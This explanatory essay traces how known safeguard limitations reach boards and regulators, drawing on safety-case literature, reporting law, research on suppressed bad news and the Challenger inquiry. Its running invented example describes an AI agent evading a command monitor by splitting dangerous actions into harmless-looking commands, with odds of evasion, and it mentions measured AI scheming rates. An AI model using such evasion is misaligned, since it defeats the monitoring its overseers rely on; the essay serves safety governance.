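# How known limitations of safeguards and safety cases reach decision-makers and outside overseers

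## What counts as a known limitation of a safeguard?

A safeguard is any technical or procedural measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from a system. Examples include a relief valve on a boiler and a program that monitors an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) and blocks commands that look dangerous. Every safeguard fails under some conditions, and the people who build, test or operate it often discover those conditions before anyone is harmed. A limitation is a condition under which a safeguard may fail, and it is known once at least one person in the organisation recognises it. A technician who has seen the relief valve stick in hard frost knows of one. To do much good, that knowledge usually has to reach someone with the authority to approve, delay or stop the activity, and in many industries a regulator or an independent reviewer needs it too.

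Organisations plan for safeguard failures. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection around the company's models, including monitors and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). If one layer fails, another may prevent the harm or raise an alert. The paper adds that a July 2026 incident involving the AI company Hugging Face showed why OpenAI should not rely on sandboxing alone. A reader might ask who at OpenAI had thought so before July, and whom they had told. Answering such questions requires a few more terms.

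### Safety cases, defeaters and residual risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A reactor operator's safety case, for example, might go through each way the cooling could fail and cite tests showing that a backup pump would keep the reactor cool. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965 and that other high-risk industries adopted it later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to judge what is acceptable.

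AI developers have only begun to write safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them "an aspirational north star". Feakins and colleagues criticise much of the AI work for relying only on tests in which the developer looked for dangerous behaviour before release and found none. They point out that aircraft makers base their argument on design decisions made throughout development, with tests as one part of it. If they are right, a flaw in the tests weakens an AI safety case more than it would an aircraft's.

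A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, or to doubt the inference from the evidence to that claim. Suppose a company's staff use AI agents to write and run code, and a monitor reads every command and is supposed to stop the dangerous ones. A tester stages 500 dangerous actions, and the monitor misses 40 of them, or 8%. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters into three types, and all three could apply to this monitor. The 40 misses are a rebutting defeater because they are a reason to think the claim "the monitor stops dangerous actions" is false. If the monitor's builders wrote the test actions, that is an undermining defeater because it makes the evidence less reliable. If the alarm sometimes sounds only after the command has finished running, the delay is an undercutting defeater because catching an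 action doesn't show that the monitor stopped it.

Residual risk is the risk left after safeguards are applied, such as the damage that the missed 8% of actions could do. The glossary entry *residual risk* from NIST, the US standards institute, gives nearly the same definition. Safety engineers understand risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a miss rate alone is not a risk estimate. A residual risk also doesn't mean that someone made a mistake. A nuclear plant always carries some chance of a radiological spill, as Feakins and colleagues note, and a "risk owner" has to decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Their AI example is a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI testing organisation, reported had cut scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. The developer might accept the remainder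 as residual risk.

A decision-maker is the person or body with authority to approve, delay or stop an activity. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company's leadership has this role. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. An outside overseer is a regulator, legislature, court or independent evaluator that examines the organisation, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which receives reports of defective reactor parts.

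### Four meanings of "the organisation knew"

After an accident, newspapers and lawyers often try to establish that the company knew. That can mean that one employee knew of the weakness, that a team had recorded it, that the person making the decision had been told, or that this person understood what it meant for the decision. In the invented company, these could happen in four different months, and the last might never happen. They can also happen out of order, as when a chief executive hears of a flaw in conversation before anyone has written it down.

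American regulators have had to choose among these meanings because a reporting deadline needs a starting point. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021) uses the widest meaning for manufacturers. A pacemaker manufacturer "becomes aware" of a reportable event, such as a death that its device may have caused, when any of its employees does, even if no one outside the service department hears of it.

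In nuclear law, by contrast, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance* defines "discovery" as the completion of the document that first identifies the problem. If an engineer notices an out-of-specification weld but doesn't document it, the deadline for evaluating the weld does not begin to run. Directors and "responsible officers", the executives with authority over the regulated activity, have a separate duty to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission once they obtain information reasonably indicating a defect.

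ECRI's *Medical Device Reporting in Ambulatory Care*, guidance from an American patient-safety organisation, describes confusion among clinics over whether their ten-day reporting period begins when a nurse learns of the event, when the risk manager does, or when staff work out that the device contributed to it. For clinics, it begins when medical personnel obtain the information.

A rule that depends on what someone understands is much harder to write. The device regulation comes closest. Under an additional test, the manufacturer also counts as aware when certain employees, including supervisors of technical staff, realise, perhaps from a trend analysis, that events call for remedial action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. This test depends on how the employee interprets the data, whereas the nuclear officer's duty begins when the officer receives information, however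 the officer interprets it.

At the other end, the boundary between a hunch and knowledge is vaguer. A tester who finds a result suspicious has not yet recognised a condition under which the monitor fails. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest a workable rule for a decision-maker who is uneasy about a safety case. The decision-maker investigates the concern, records it as resolved if the investigation settles it, and otherwise treats it as a defeater. Testers could apply the same rule to suspicious results.

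### The route from discovery to disclosure

A limitation has to pass through seven steps before it can affect a decision and outsiders can check that decision. It can get lost at any of them.

| Step | What has to happen | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone recognises a condition under which the safeguard fails | Nobody looks, or the tests contain only easy cases |
| Recording | Someone writes it down where others will find it | It stays in one person's memory or a chat thread |
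| Assessment of severity | Someone works out how likely the failure is and how much harm it could do | An average hides the worst case |
| Escalation | Someone passes it to a person with more authority | It stops at a middle manager, or goes up as a reassuring adjective |
| Comprehension | The decision-maker grasps what it changes | The decision-maker reads a number and cannot tell what follows from it |
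| Decision | The decision-maker accepts the risk, refuses it or sets conditions | Approval goes through and nobody has weighed the weakness |
| Disclosure outside | An overseer learns of the weakness and of the decision | The overseer gets the conclusion without the weakness |

In some industries, the law sets parts of this route. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect*, a nuclear firm has 60 days from discovery to evaluate a possible defect, and must send the Commission an interim report if it cannot finish in time. Once the evaluation confirms a defect, the firm's procedures must ensure that a director or responsible officer is told within five working days. After the officer is told, the firm has two days to notify the Commission by fax or telephone and 30 days to notify it in writing. The firm must disclose the defect even if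 it has not yet decided on a remedy, although the written report has to describe any corrective action taken or planned. The timetable does not require anyone to check whether the officer has understood the problem.

The invented company has no such timetable. Its tester finds the 8% miss rate because she thought to include 60 actions that an agent splits into several harmless-looking commands. The monitor misses 30 of those and only 10 of the other 440. If she had left out the split actions, she would have measured a miss rate of about 2%. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) identifies confirmation bias as a natural risk of this work, since the people writing a safety case are trying to support the system. It recommends a documented search for defeaters, which can extend to a "countercase" arguing that the main claim is false.

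If the tester writes down only "miss rate 8%", she leaves out the more important fact, that the monitor misses half of all split actions. She would note that fact on the standard record that *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes, which has fields for the rationale behind a doubt, its underlying assumptions and its severity. The rationale matters most when somebody dismisses the doubt, because a later reviewer can then audit the reasoning.

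Her team leader assesses severity. Suppose an agent makes ten dangerous attempts, each with an independent 8% chance of getting past the monitor. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. If the agent always splits its commands, each attempt has a 50% chance and the total rises to about 99.9%. If the company shuts the agent down at the first alarm, the agent has to get past the monitor on its first attempt, so the chances fall to 8% and 50%. To estimate the risk, the leader also needs to know how often agents attempt such things and what one success could destroy. If he skips these calculations and, correctly, marks the result only as an improvement on last year's monitor, which missed 15%, the board still won't know how much the new monitor misses.

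His summary goes to the head of safety, who has one page for the board and writes that the monitor is "effective". Nobody has lied, since a monitor that catches 92% of staged attacks is effective in the ordinary sense, and criticism tends to get milder as it is passed up an organisation, for reasons that researchers have studied at length. But the directors have no means of questioning the conclusion. A second reporting channel might have helped. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes several ways to handle the findings of outside evaluators who review a developer. There may be no agreed procedure, or the evaluators may have to share findings with a designated senior employee, such as the Responsible Scaling Officer at the AI company Anthropic. Serious or unresolved concerns could then go to the board or a government body.

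Even if the page had given the 8% figure, the directors might have taken it as a good score. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers should be able to reason about the safety case, explain it, predict how it would behave if something changed, challenge it and revise it. They may defer to experts on parts beyond their own competence if they state why that trust is warranted. They also keep a register of what they do not understand and mark whether the decision depends on each entry. For example, a director should be able to say what happens when an agent splits a command, but need not know how the monitor classifies one. The scheme is attractive, but Barrett and colleagues have so far tried it only on a fictional robotics company and on the argument of a book about AI extinction risk. They have not yet checked whether their tests can measure a decision-maker's understanding.

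Directors who understand the limitation can approve the agents, refuse them, or keep them away from important servers until the monitor can handle split commands. They can apply a standard from British safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an owner may stop reducing a risk once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sets out a method in which a safety case stays incomplete until its writers have either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The board that read "effective" did neither before approving the agents, so the company took on a risk that no director had considered.

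The last step is disclosure. The company copies the word "effective" into its system card, a developer's published account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards, and a regulator who reads the card is then as poorly informed as the board. Companies have a good reason to keep some details from the public, since a public note that the monitor misses split commands would show attackers how to evade it, but that reason doesn't apply to a confidential report to the regulator. Company policies can be vague about this step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework 10% for sharing information with industry peers and government bodies, because the framework mentioned such bodies only as sources of advice.

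### Undiscovered, untransmitted and accepted risks

Suppose an agent at the invented company splits a command, gets past the monitor and deletes a customer's records. The same damage could come about in three ways. In the first, the tester never tried split commands and nobody knew about the weakness. In the second, she knew, but the board read that the monitor was "effective". In the third, the directors saw the figures for split commands, judged that the agents' usefulness outweighed the danger, and signed. The first case calls for better testing. The third may call for better judgement, or for no change at all, since a sensible bet can still lose. The second is the only case in which someone at the company knew about the weakness but the people making the decision weren't told, and that is the failure at issue here.

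Hindsight makes these histories harder to judge. Investigators who search the records for split commands after the accident find the tester's note, which now looks like a plain warning. Before the accident it was one entry among perhaps hundreds, most of which never led to anything. The note shows that an employee knew and that a record existed, but not whether the directors had heard or, if they had, whether they ignored the warning or weighed it and accepted the risk. Dated documents are better evidence on these questions than memory, so it is useful that the Code of Federal Regulations requires nuclear firms to state in their written report when they obtained the information about a defect. A signed register of the kind Barrett and colleagues propose would provide similar evidence for an accepted risk.

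Some cases don't fit neatly into one category. If the tester wanted to try split commands and her manager cut the test to save a week, nobody discovered the 50% miss rate, but she and her manager both knew that the monitor was untested against such commands. That gap is itself a known limitation, and the board should have heard about it. In another case, the team leader may look at the 8%, decide that the company can live with it, and close the entry. The risk is then formally accepted by someone who had no authority to accept it for the company, and the directors who had that authority never learned that they had a decision to make.

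## Why do warnings weaken on the way up?

At the invented company, only two people stood between the tester who found the weakness with split commands and the board that read "effective". Researchers have been trying to explain losses like this since the 1950s. Some of their explanations involve fear, while others involve only busy readers and limited space. The evidence comes from experiments on students, interviews with employees and executives, and accident inquiry reports, so some of it applies better than the rest to a company deciding whether to approve a risky system.

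### Conclusions without their evidence

The simplest explanation comes from March and Simon (1993), in *Organizations*, a work of organisation theory first published in 1958. People draw conclusions from evidence and pass on the conclusions without the evidence, which March and Simon called uncertainty absorption. The next reader gets a firmer statement than the evidence supports and has little to check it against, so whoever writes the summary gains a good deal of influence over the decision. The team leader's phrase "improvement on last year's monitor" left out the doubt about how often agents split their commands, and the head of safety's "effective" then left out the miss rate as well.

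March and Simon described uncertainty absorption but did not measure how much information is lost. It is not always a fault, since a board that received every log file would struggle to make decisions. The harm depends on whether the missing doubt would have changed the decision. The directors did not need to know whether the true overall miss rate was 7% or 9%, but they needed to know about the split commands.

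Even people who aren't afraid to report their doubts sometimes leave them out. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says some experts feel that an explicit statement of uncertainty conveys more precision than they have. A tester who doesn't know how often agents split commands might think that "between 1% and 30% of the time" looks like false rigour, and write nothing. Decision-makers then have to guess how strong the evidence is.

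The selection may even start in memory, before anyone writes anything. Manis, Cornell and Moore (1974) describe an earlier experiment in which people read arguments for and against lowering the voting age. The experimenters told them they would use the material in a speech contest sponsored by either supporters or opponents of the change. A week later, they remembered more of the points that suited their expected audience. A speech contest is an extreme case because it rewards one-sidedness. Still, a team leader who expects to address a board keen to approve the agents may honestly recall the good results better than the bad ones.

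### Loss at each handover

Summarising does more damage when people do it repeatedly. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, built an economic model on this idea to explain why firms don't grow without limit. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people retell a passage or redraw a picture from the previous person's version. In one chain of eighteen people, a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat. Bartlett noticed that his subjects were often quite satisfied they had passed on everything important.

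Williamson wrote α for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If α is the same at every step down a firm with n levels, the fraction of the top's intentions carried out at the bottom is αⁿ⁻¹. With α at 0.9 and four levels, that is 0.9³, or about 73%. If each manager supervises s people, adding a level multiplies the number of production workers by s but useful output by only αs, and the firm must pay for the additional managers. Past a certain number of levels, the extra cost exceeds the extra revenue. Firms with a higher α can add more levels before reaching that point.

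Control suffers in Williamson's model because information deteriorates on the way up, so the person at the top gives worse orders, and those orders then deteriorate on the way down. Williamson expected some loss even where subordinates wanted exactly what their superiors wanted. If he was right, a company could lose warnings even if its people were brave and loyal.

The same multiplication applies to a single warning. Suppose it has to go from the tester to her team leader, then to a department head, the head of safety, the chief executive and finally the board, and that each of these five handovers preserves it with probability 0.8. It reaches the board with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so about two in three such warnings are lost even though each handover is fairly reliable.

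A second route makes the warning more likely to arrive. If the tester can also send it through another chain of five people, independent of the first, each chain fails with probability 0.67 and both fail with probability 0.67², or 0.45, so at least one copy arrives with probability 0.55. Shortening the single route from five handovers to three would be almost as effective, with a 0.51 probability that the warning arrives.

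Real routes are seldom independent, mainly because they run through the same people. If both chains end with the chief executive briefing the board, the probability that the warning arrives drops from 0.55 to 0.52. If they share the last three handovers, it drops to 0.45. Routes may also depend on the same document, and if the tester's note leaves out the split commands, adding routes won't restore them. Pressure can also affect both routes at once. In the week before a launch, each handover might preserve a warning with probability 0.6, so the probability of delivery would be 0.08 with one route and 0.15 with two. If the routes always succeed or fail together, the second one doesn't improve the chance of delivery.

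The 0.8 is an invented figure, and the calculation treats a warning as either intact or gone, whereas the tester's warning lost one part at a time. Neither the calculation nor Williamson's model accounts for repair, such as when a department head reads "effective" and phones to ask what the monitor misses. Economists have also disputed Williamson's conclusion about firms. Calvo and colleagues showed that if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring their performance, the height of the hierarchy does not limit the firm's size. Their argument concerns effort, but something similar may hold for reporting. A manager who knows that the board sometimes reads the original test results has a reason to summarise them fairly.

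### Reluctance to give bad news

Bad news is at a further disadvantage. *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes a 1970 experiment in which the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser gave 36 people a dummy task. While each person worked, an experimenter came in and announced that an absent participant should call home for good news or, in other sessions, bad news. The experimenters then left, and soon afterwards the absent participant, who was secretly working for them, walked in.

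Thirty-five of the 36 participants told the newcomer about the message. When the news was good, 82% also said so, but when it was bad only 26% did, even though the newcomer asked whether they knew anything else about the call. Rosen and Tesser named this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. Similarly, the head of safety told the board about the monitor but not what the monitor missed.

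In a 1972 follow-up, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee used a waiting room and two actors, one of whom was expecting news by phone. When the uninvolved actor came back first, 85% of the subjects said that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. When the actor expecting the news came back first, all of the subjects passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. People seem to hold back mainly from the person the news will hurt. A monitor's failure hurts the manager who promised to have the agents running by spring far more than it hurts an auditor, so people would probably tell the auditor more readily, though the experiment did not test that situation.

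Psychologists have offered two main motives for hesitating to share bad news: people may want to spare the recipient, or they may fear that the recipient will think less of them. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, reports that earlier experiments mostly favoured the second motive but had mostly looked at strangers. He timed how long 165 people waited before telling a close friend or a stranger the score on a phony test. They waited longer when the score was low, but friendship made no detectable difference, so the result doesn't settle which motive matters more.

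Two of Dibble's other results bear more directly on safety testing. People delivering scores questioned the test's validity only when the score was low. A manager who does the same with a monitor's results will look for flaws in the test after every bad result and accept good results without checking. Another experiment, with 114 participants, included average scores. Delay and reluctance rose steadily as the score fell, so people were slower to deliver an average score than a good one. This also suggests that earlier experiments had not merely measured eagerness to share good news.

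Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. Dibble cites a study of an agency that gave aid to disabled people, where staff took longer to communicate refusals than approvals. In the 1979 article *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, experimenters "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt. Finders sent on more of the cards with favourable messages than unfavourable ones, but only when the message was important, and the pattern did not appear in Madrid.

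Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who relayed decisions on budget requests to the supervisors below them. They predicted that the students would use memos to avoid delivering rejections in person, but the students chose to deliver bad news face to face more often than by memo or telephone. This is weak evidence about silence, because the experimenters told the students to pass on every decision and recorded only which channel they used. The result does suggest that people may behave differently once delivering the news is part of their job.

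In most of these experiments the messenger had little to lose. The recipient was often a stranger who had no say over the messenger's pay, and the news was about a family matter or a test score. People are probably more reluctant to give bad news to someone they depend on. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reviews studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors. The tendency seemed strongest among people who wanted promotion and people who distrusted their supervisor, although Milliken and colleagues warn that the evidence is inconsistent.

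### Silence as a shared belief

The MUM effect describes one person's reluctance to pass on a piece of bad news. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, argued that whole organisations can fall silent, because managers' beliefs and the organisation's structure create a climate in which people routinely withhold concerns. Employees see what happens to colleagues who speak up, talk about it among themselves, and come to believe that speaking is dangerous or pointless. A new tester can pick up this belief from colleagues in her first month, before she has anything to report.

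The early evidence for this theory was thin. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. But someone who doesn't feel encouraged to express opinions can still report a fault such as a broken valve.

Milliken and colleagues then interviewed 40 full-time employees, for 25 to 45 minutes each, about what they had kept to themselves, and sorted the answers into categories developed from the transcripts. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with their bosses. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said they definitely were not.

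The remainder could speak only to certain people or about certain issues. Most of them felt free to discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems with the organisation. At the invented company, the tester could report an 8% miss rate, since that is her task, but would hesitate to say that the company's tests are generally too easy. People most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned. Another 35% mentioned problems with the organisation's processes or performance, or ideas for improving them. A man at a not-for-profit organisation said that staff generally didn't tell project directors about holes in the research process.

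Employees most often stayed silent because they feared being labelled something bad, such as "troublemaker", and damaging valued relationships, according to NYU Stern's *Professor Frances Milliken and Professor Elizabeth Morrison's joint research on employee silence* (2015). The third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes later research, consisting of a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries, which found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in silence.

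The 85% comes from volunteers whom Milliken and colleagues recruited from four part-time MBA classes at one big-city university. The volunteers knew the topic in advance and were offered a raffle for a restaurant voucher. Nearly a third worked in financial services, and others in fields such as consulting and advertising, where mistakes are rarely fatal. The figure also counts people, not concerns. Someone who kept quiet once in four years counts as much as someone who keeps quiet every week, so the relay calculation can't use the 85% as the chance that a warning disappears. The interviews are good evidence of which subjects people avoid and how they explain it to themselves.

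### Managers who would rather not hear

Warnings can also weaken because of the people who receive them. In *Averting Disaster Before It Strikes*, a handbook on how companies conceal risks from themselves, Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) asked why managers avoid hearing bad news. They interviewed 100 executives at 65 companies in power, oil and gas, mining, chemicals and similar industries. When asked who creates a climate in which people can't talk about problems, 97 of the 100 put most of the blame on managers, and none put it mainly on employees.

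The most common explanation, given by 58 of the executives, was money. Serious problems are expensive to fix, and owners have already set strict targets for profit and production. A manager who hears about a cracked turbine must either spend money that is not in the budget or decide not to fix it. Several of the other reasons come in pairs, one explaining why managers avoid a conversation and the other why employees avoid the same one. The percentages are the shares of executives who gave each reason.

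| Subject | Why managers avoid hearing | Why employees keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | The problem would expose their own past decisions (38%) | They expect to get the blame for whatever they report (63%) |
| Who has to fix it | Once told, they would have to solve it (36%) | They would have to solve it with no extra resources (27%) |
| Self-reliance | They expect staff to handle problems in their own area (28%) | They are confident that they can fix it alone (13%) |
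| Seriousness | Most reported problems look minor to them (23%) | They lack the training or experience to judge the risk (22%) |
| Company culture | They grew up in a culture of "no bad news" (15%) | They go along with the culture they find (43%) |

A further 27% said that some managers prefer not to know, hoping to escape responsibility, including legal responsibility, if things go wrong. Chernov and colleagues call this irrational but understandable, and note that after major accidents some senior executives did avoid criminal liability by saying they hadn't known, which their subordinates could not claim. How well this works depends partly on how the law defines knowledge. An executive at an American pacemaker manufacturer gains the company no time by avoiding bad news, because the law treats what any employee knows as known to the company.

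Chernov and colleagues' sample is closer to hazardous work than a New York MBA class. The executives were also criticising their own group, which makes the figure of 97 more believable than if it had come from employees. But they were partly guessing about employees' motives. An executive may think that staff fear for their careers when they have actually stopped expecting him to act. Only 21% of the executives said that employees find reporting pointless because managers ignored earlier warnings, and it would help to ask employees the same question.

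### Warnings in the record before accidents

Accident inquiries add memos and dates to what people are willing to say in interviews about their silence. *Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) summarises the British sociologist Barry Turner's study of 84 accident inquiry reports that the British government had published over eleven years. Turner found that disasters had long incubation periods, during which errors accumulated and people missed or misunderstood the warning signs. He called such disasters failures of foresight.

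He found four common patterns in these periods. People started from wrong assumptions and so misread events. They could not handle the amount of information in a complicated situation. Violations of safety precautions went unnoticed because the rules were ambiguous or nobody was sure how to deal with a violation. And people were reluctant to fear the worst. Often somebody had the relevant information, but it was buried in irrelevant material, came to light only at the moment of crisis, or reached an official who took a passive view of the job. In some cases the recipient had the separate pieces of information but could not put them together.

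In several of these patterns, the warning reached the right person and failed anyway. Choo's later examples include Barings, an old London merchant bank. In mid-1994, its internal auditors reported that Nick Leeson was in charge of both trading and the back office in Singapore, and recommended separating the two roles. The chief executive of the investment banking group and the group finance director were among those who saw the report. By February 1995 nobody had separated the roles, and Leeson's unauthorised trading had lost about $1 billion and ruined the bank. His managers saw him as the man who would bring them profits in Asia, and they discounted the warning.

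Choo calls this risk denial. He distinguishes it from an epistemic blind spot, where a warning doesn't fit what people already believe. In July 2001, an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to colleagues that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. US intelligence officials generally believed at the time that an attack was more likely to come overseas, and the FBI even told agents in Yemen to leave for fear of one. Choo's third category is a structural impediment, where people recognise the warning but rules and divided roles prevent them from responding effectively. This overlaps with structural secrecy, where the division of labour hides information that nobody means to conceal. Research on NASA has added normalisation of deviance, where people get used to a fault because it has not yet hurt anyone.

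Turner's evidence is useful because it covers real decisions that ended in deaths or large losses, but it includes only organisations that had accidents. Other firms may have had equally muddled files and ignored equally plain memos without an accident, so no inquiry examined them. The 84 reports therefore show what usually comes before a disaster, but a manager who receives such a memo can't use them to estimate how likely a disaster is.

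### The case for filtering

Turner's point about irrelevant material is also an argument for holding some reports back, because a board that tried to read everything would miss things too. *From Shakespeare to Simon* (Slovic, 1972) reviewed evidence that people's limited memory and attention lead them to use simple strategies, which sometimes produce good decisions and sometimes serious mistakes. Shortening reports for the board partly protects it from those mistakes.

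Suppose a company's staff file 500 reports in a year, 10 of them serious. Someone screens them, catching 90% of the serious ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the rest, so the leaders receive 9 serious reports and 49 harmless ones. The share of serious reports in what they read rises from 2% to about 16%. At ten minutes a report, their reading time falls from 83 hours to under 10, but one serious report never reaches them.

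Even with this screen, five flags in six are false alarms. A chief executive who has read a dozen false alarms in a row will probably read the next report less carefully, and may decide that the safety staff exaggerate. Among Chernov's executives, 23% said that managers see most reported problems as unimportant, and those managers may be right. Putting the 58 flags through a second, equally good and independent screen would leave 13 reports on average, 8 of them serious, but two of the original ten serious problems would now be missing.

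The averages also don't show which reports the screen discards. Suppose nine of the ten serious reports describe familiar faults and the tenth describes something new, such as an agent that splits its commands. A screen that recognises only familiar faults will catch 90% of these reports but miss the new kind every time. Adding a second screen that misses the same faults will not help, just as a second route through the same people doesn't.

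Leaders need warnings filtered by likely harm. A manager may instead set aside problems because they would cost too much to fix, though there is no reason to think expensive problems are less dangerous. Another may set aside problems because they come from the office complainer, and one who demands proof before passing anything on will lose early suspicions, which are the cheapest to act on. Such filters are hard to detect from their results alone. In the example, the screen rejects 442 reports, one of them serious, and an auditor who rereads 50 of the rejects at random has about one chance in nine of finding it.

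## What happened to the engineers' warnings at NASA?

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard. Engineers had known for years about the faults that destroyed them. The two inquiries published enough memos and testimony to trace each warning from one person to the next and see where it changed.

### Burned seals and closed files

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle at launch. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in segments in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint between segments, and neither organisation expected hot gas to touch them. The designers also expected the joint to close under pressure, but in a 1977 test it bent open, which could prevent the secondary ring from sealing. The Rogers Commission's *Report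 of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) says that Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, called the unchanged design unacceptable that October. Ray then wrote two memos for his branch chief to sign, and the Commission found no reply to either.

On the second flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring, and nobody raised it at the review before the third flight. A year later, Marshall accepted that the secondary ring might not work once the joint had opened and reclassified the joint as having no backup, but managers kept relying on the secondary ring. When more rings burned in 1984, Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and pointed to a laboratory ring that had sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA continued flying on the basis of that margin, which was about 5%.

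After a flight in April 1985, inspectors found that a primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches. The secondary ring behind it had begun to burn. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, responded in July with a launch constraint, which marks an open problem that someone must resolve or justify before each flight. He then waived it six times in a row. The constraint covered only the nozzle joint, not the field joints, which workers assembled at the launch site and one of which failed on Challenger.

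NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints upwards, but the Rogers Commission concluded that the managers above Mulloy apparently did not know of this one. In December a Marshall director wanted old problems closed. Brian Russell of Thiokol proposed closing this one, although his team was still looking for a fix. When the Commission's chairman asked why, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Because the tracking system listed the problem as closed by 23 January 1986, nobody raised the constraint at Challenger's final reviews. Mulloy called the entry an error.

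### How the temperature warning faded

Before each flight, contractors certified their parts to project managers such as Mulloy, at what NASA called Level III. The project managers answered to Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager in Houston (Level II), who answered to Jesse Moore, the associate administrator in Washington (Level I).

In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its joints at 53°F, the coldest yet, and hot gas got past the primary rings in two field joints. Thiokol concluded that low temperature had made this more likely, and Mulloy took an 18-page briefing with that conclusion to the next review. When Marshall reported to Level I on 21 February, the briefing had been cut to a one-page chart that described the risk as acceptable and left out temperature, a clear example of what March and Simon call uncertainty absorption.

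Thiokol then squeezed O-rings between metal plates and moved the plates apart, as the joint would do at ignition. At 100°F the rubber stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact when the engineers stopped the test after ten minutes. The critical period in a real booster lasted about 0.6 seconds. Thiokol sent these results to Marshall in August 1985 but did not mention temperature in a presentation there the next month.

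Headquarters learned about part of the problem. On 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall managers listed the known cases of erosion for officials in Washington and called the weak secondary seal in the field joint "most critical", but said the shuttle could safely keep flying. The Rogers Commission thought the history of erosion alone should have led to corrective action before the next flight.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had put the danger more bluntly in a memo on 31 July. He wrote that if a field joint failed as the nozzle joint had, it was "a jump ball" whether it would hold, and the result could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". The copy of the memo published by the Online Ethics Center is addressed to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. Lund set up the team that Boisjoly asked for, but by October its members were complaining that nobody would help them. Robert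 Ebeling, a manager involved in the work, began one report with "HELP!" and told the team that Thiokol should stop shipping motors. When the Commission later asked whether he had voiced this concern, he said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

The day before the launch, Ebeling heard that the temperature at the pad might fall to 18°F overnight. Thiokol called Marshall about this at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, thought that Thiokol wanted a delay and suggested alerting Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, was on the same call and thought Thiokol was only raising questions. Reinartz told the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to take the issue to Level II.

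In a longer call that began at 8:45 pm, Boisjoly explained that cold rubber would seal more slowly. Someone asked him to quantify his concern, and he could not. Someone else pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Lund recommended waiting until the joints reached 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch. He accepted that he might have said the rule could delay the shuttle until April.

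Thiokol asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued with photographs and a sketch until they saw that they weren't persuading the managers. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers agreed to recommend launching. Lund said afterwards that Thiokol normally had to prove its boosters were ready, but that night its managers had felt they had to prove the boosters would fail and had been unable to.

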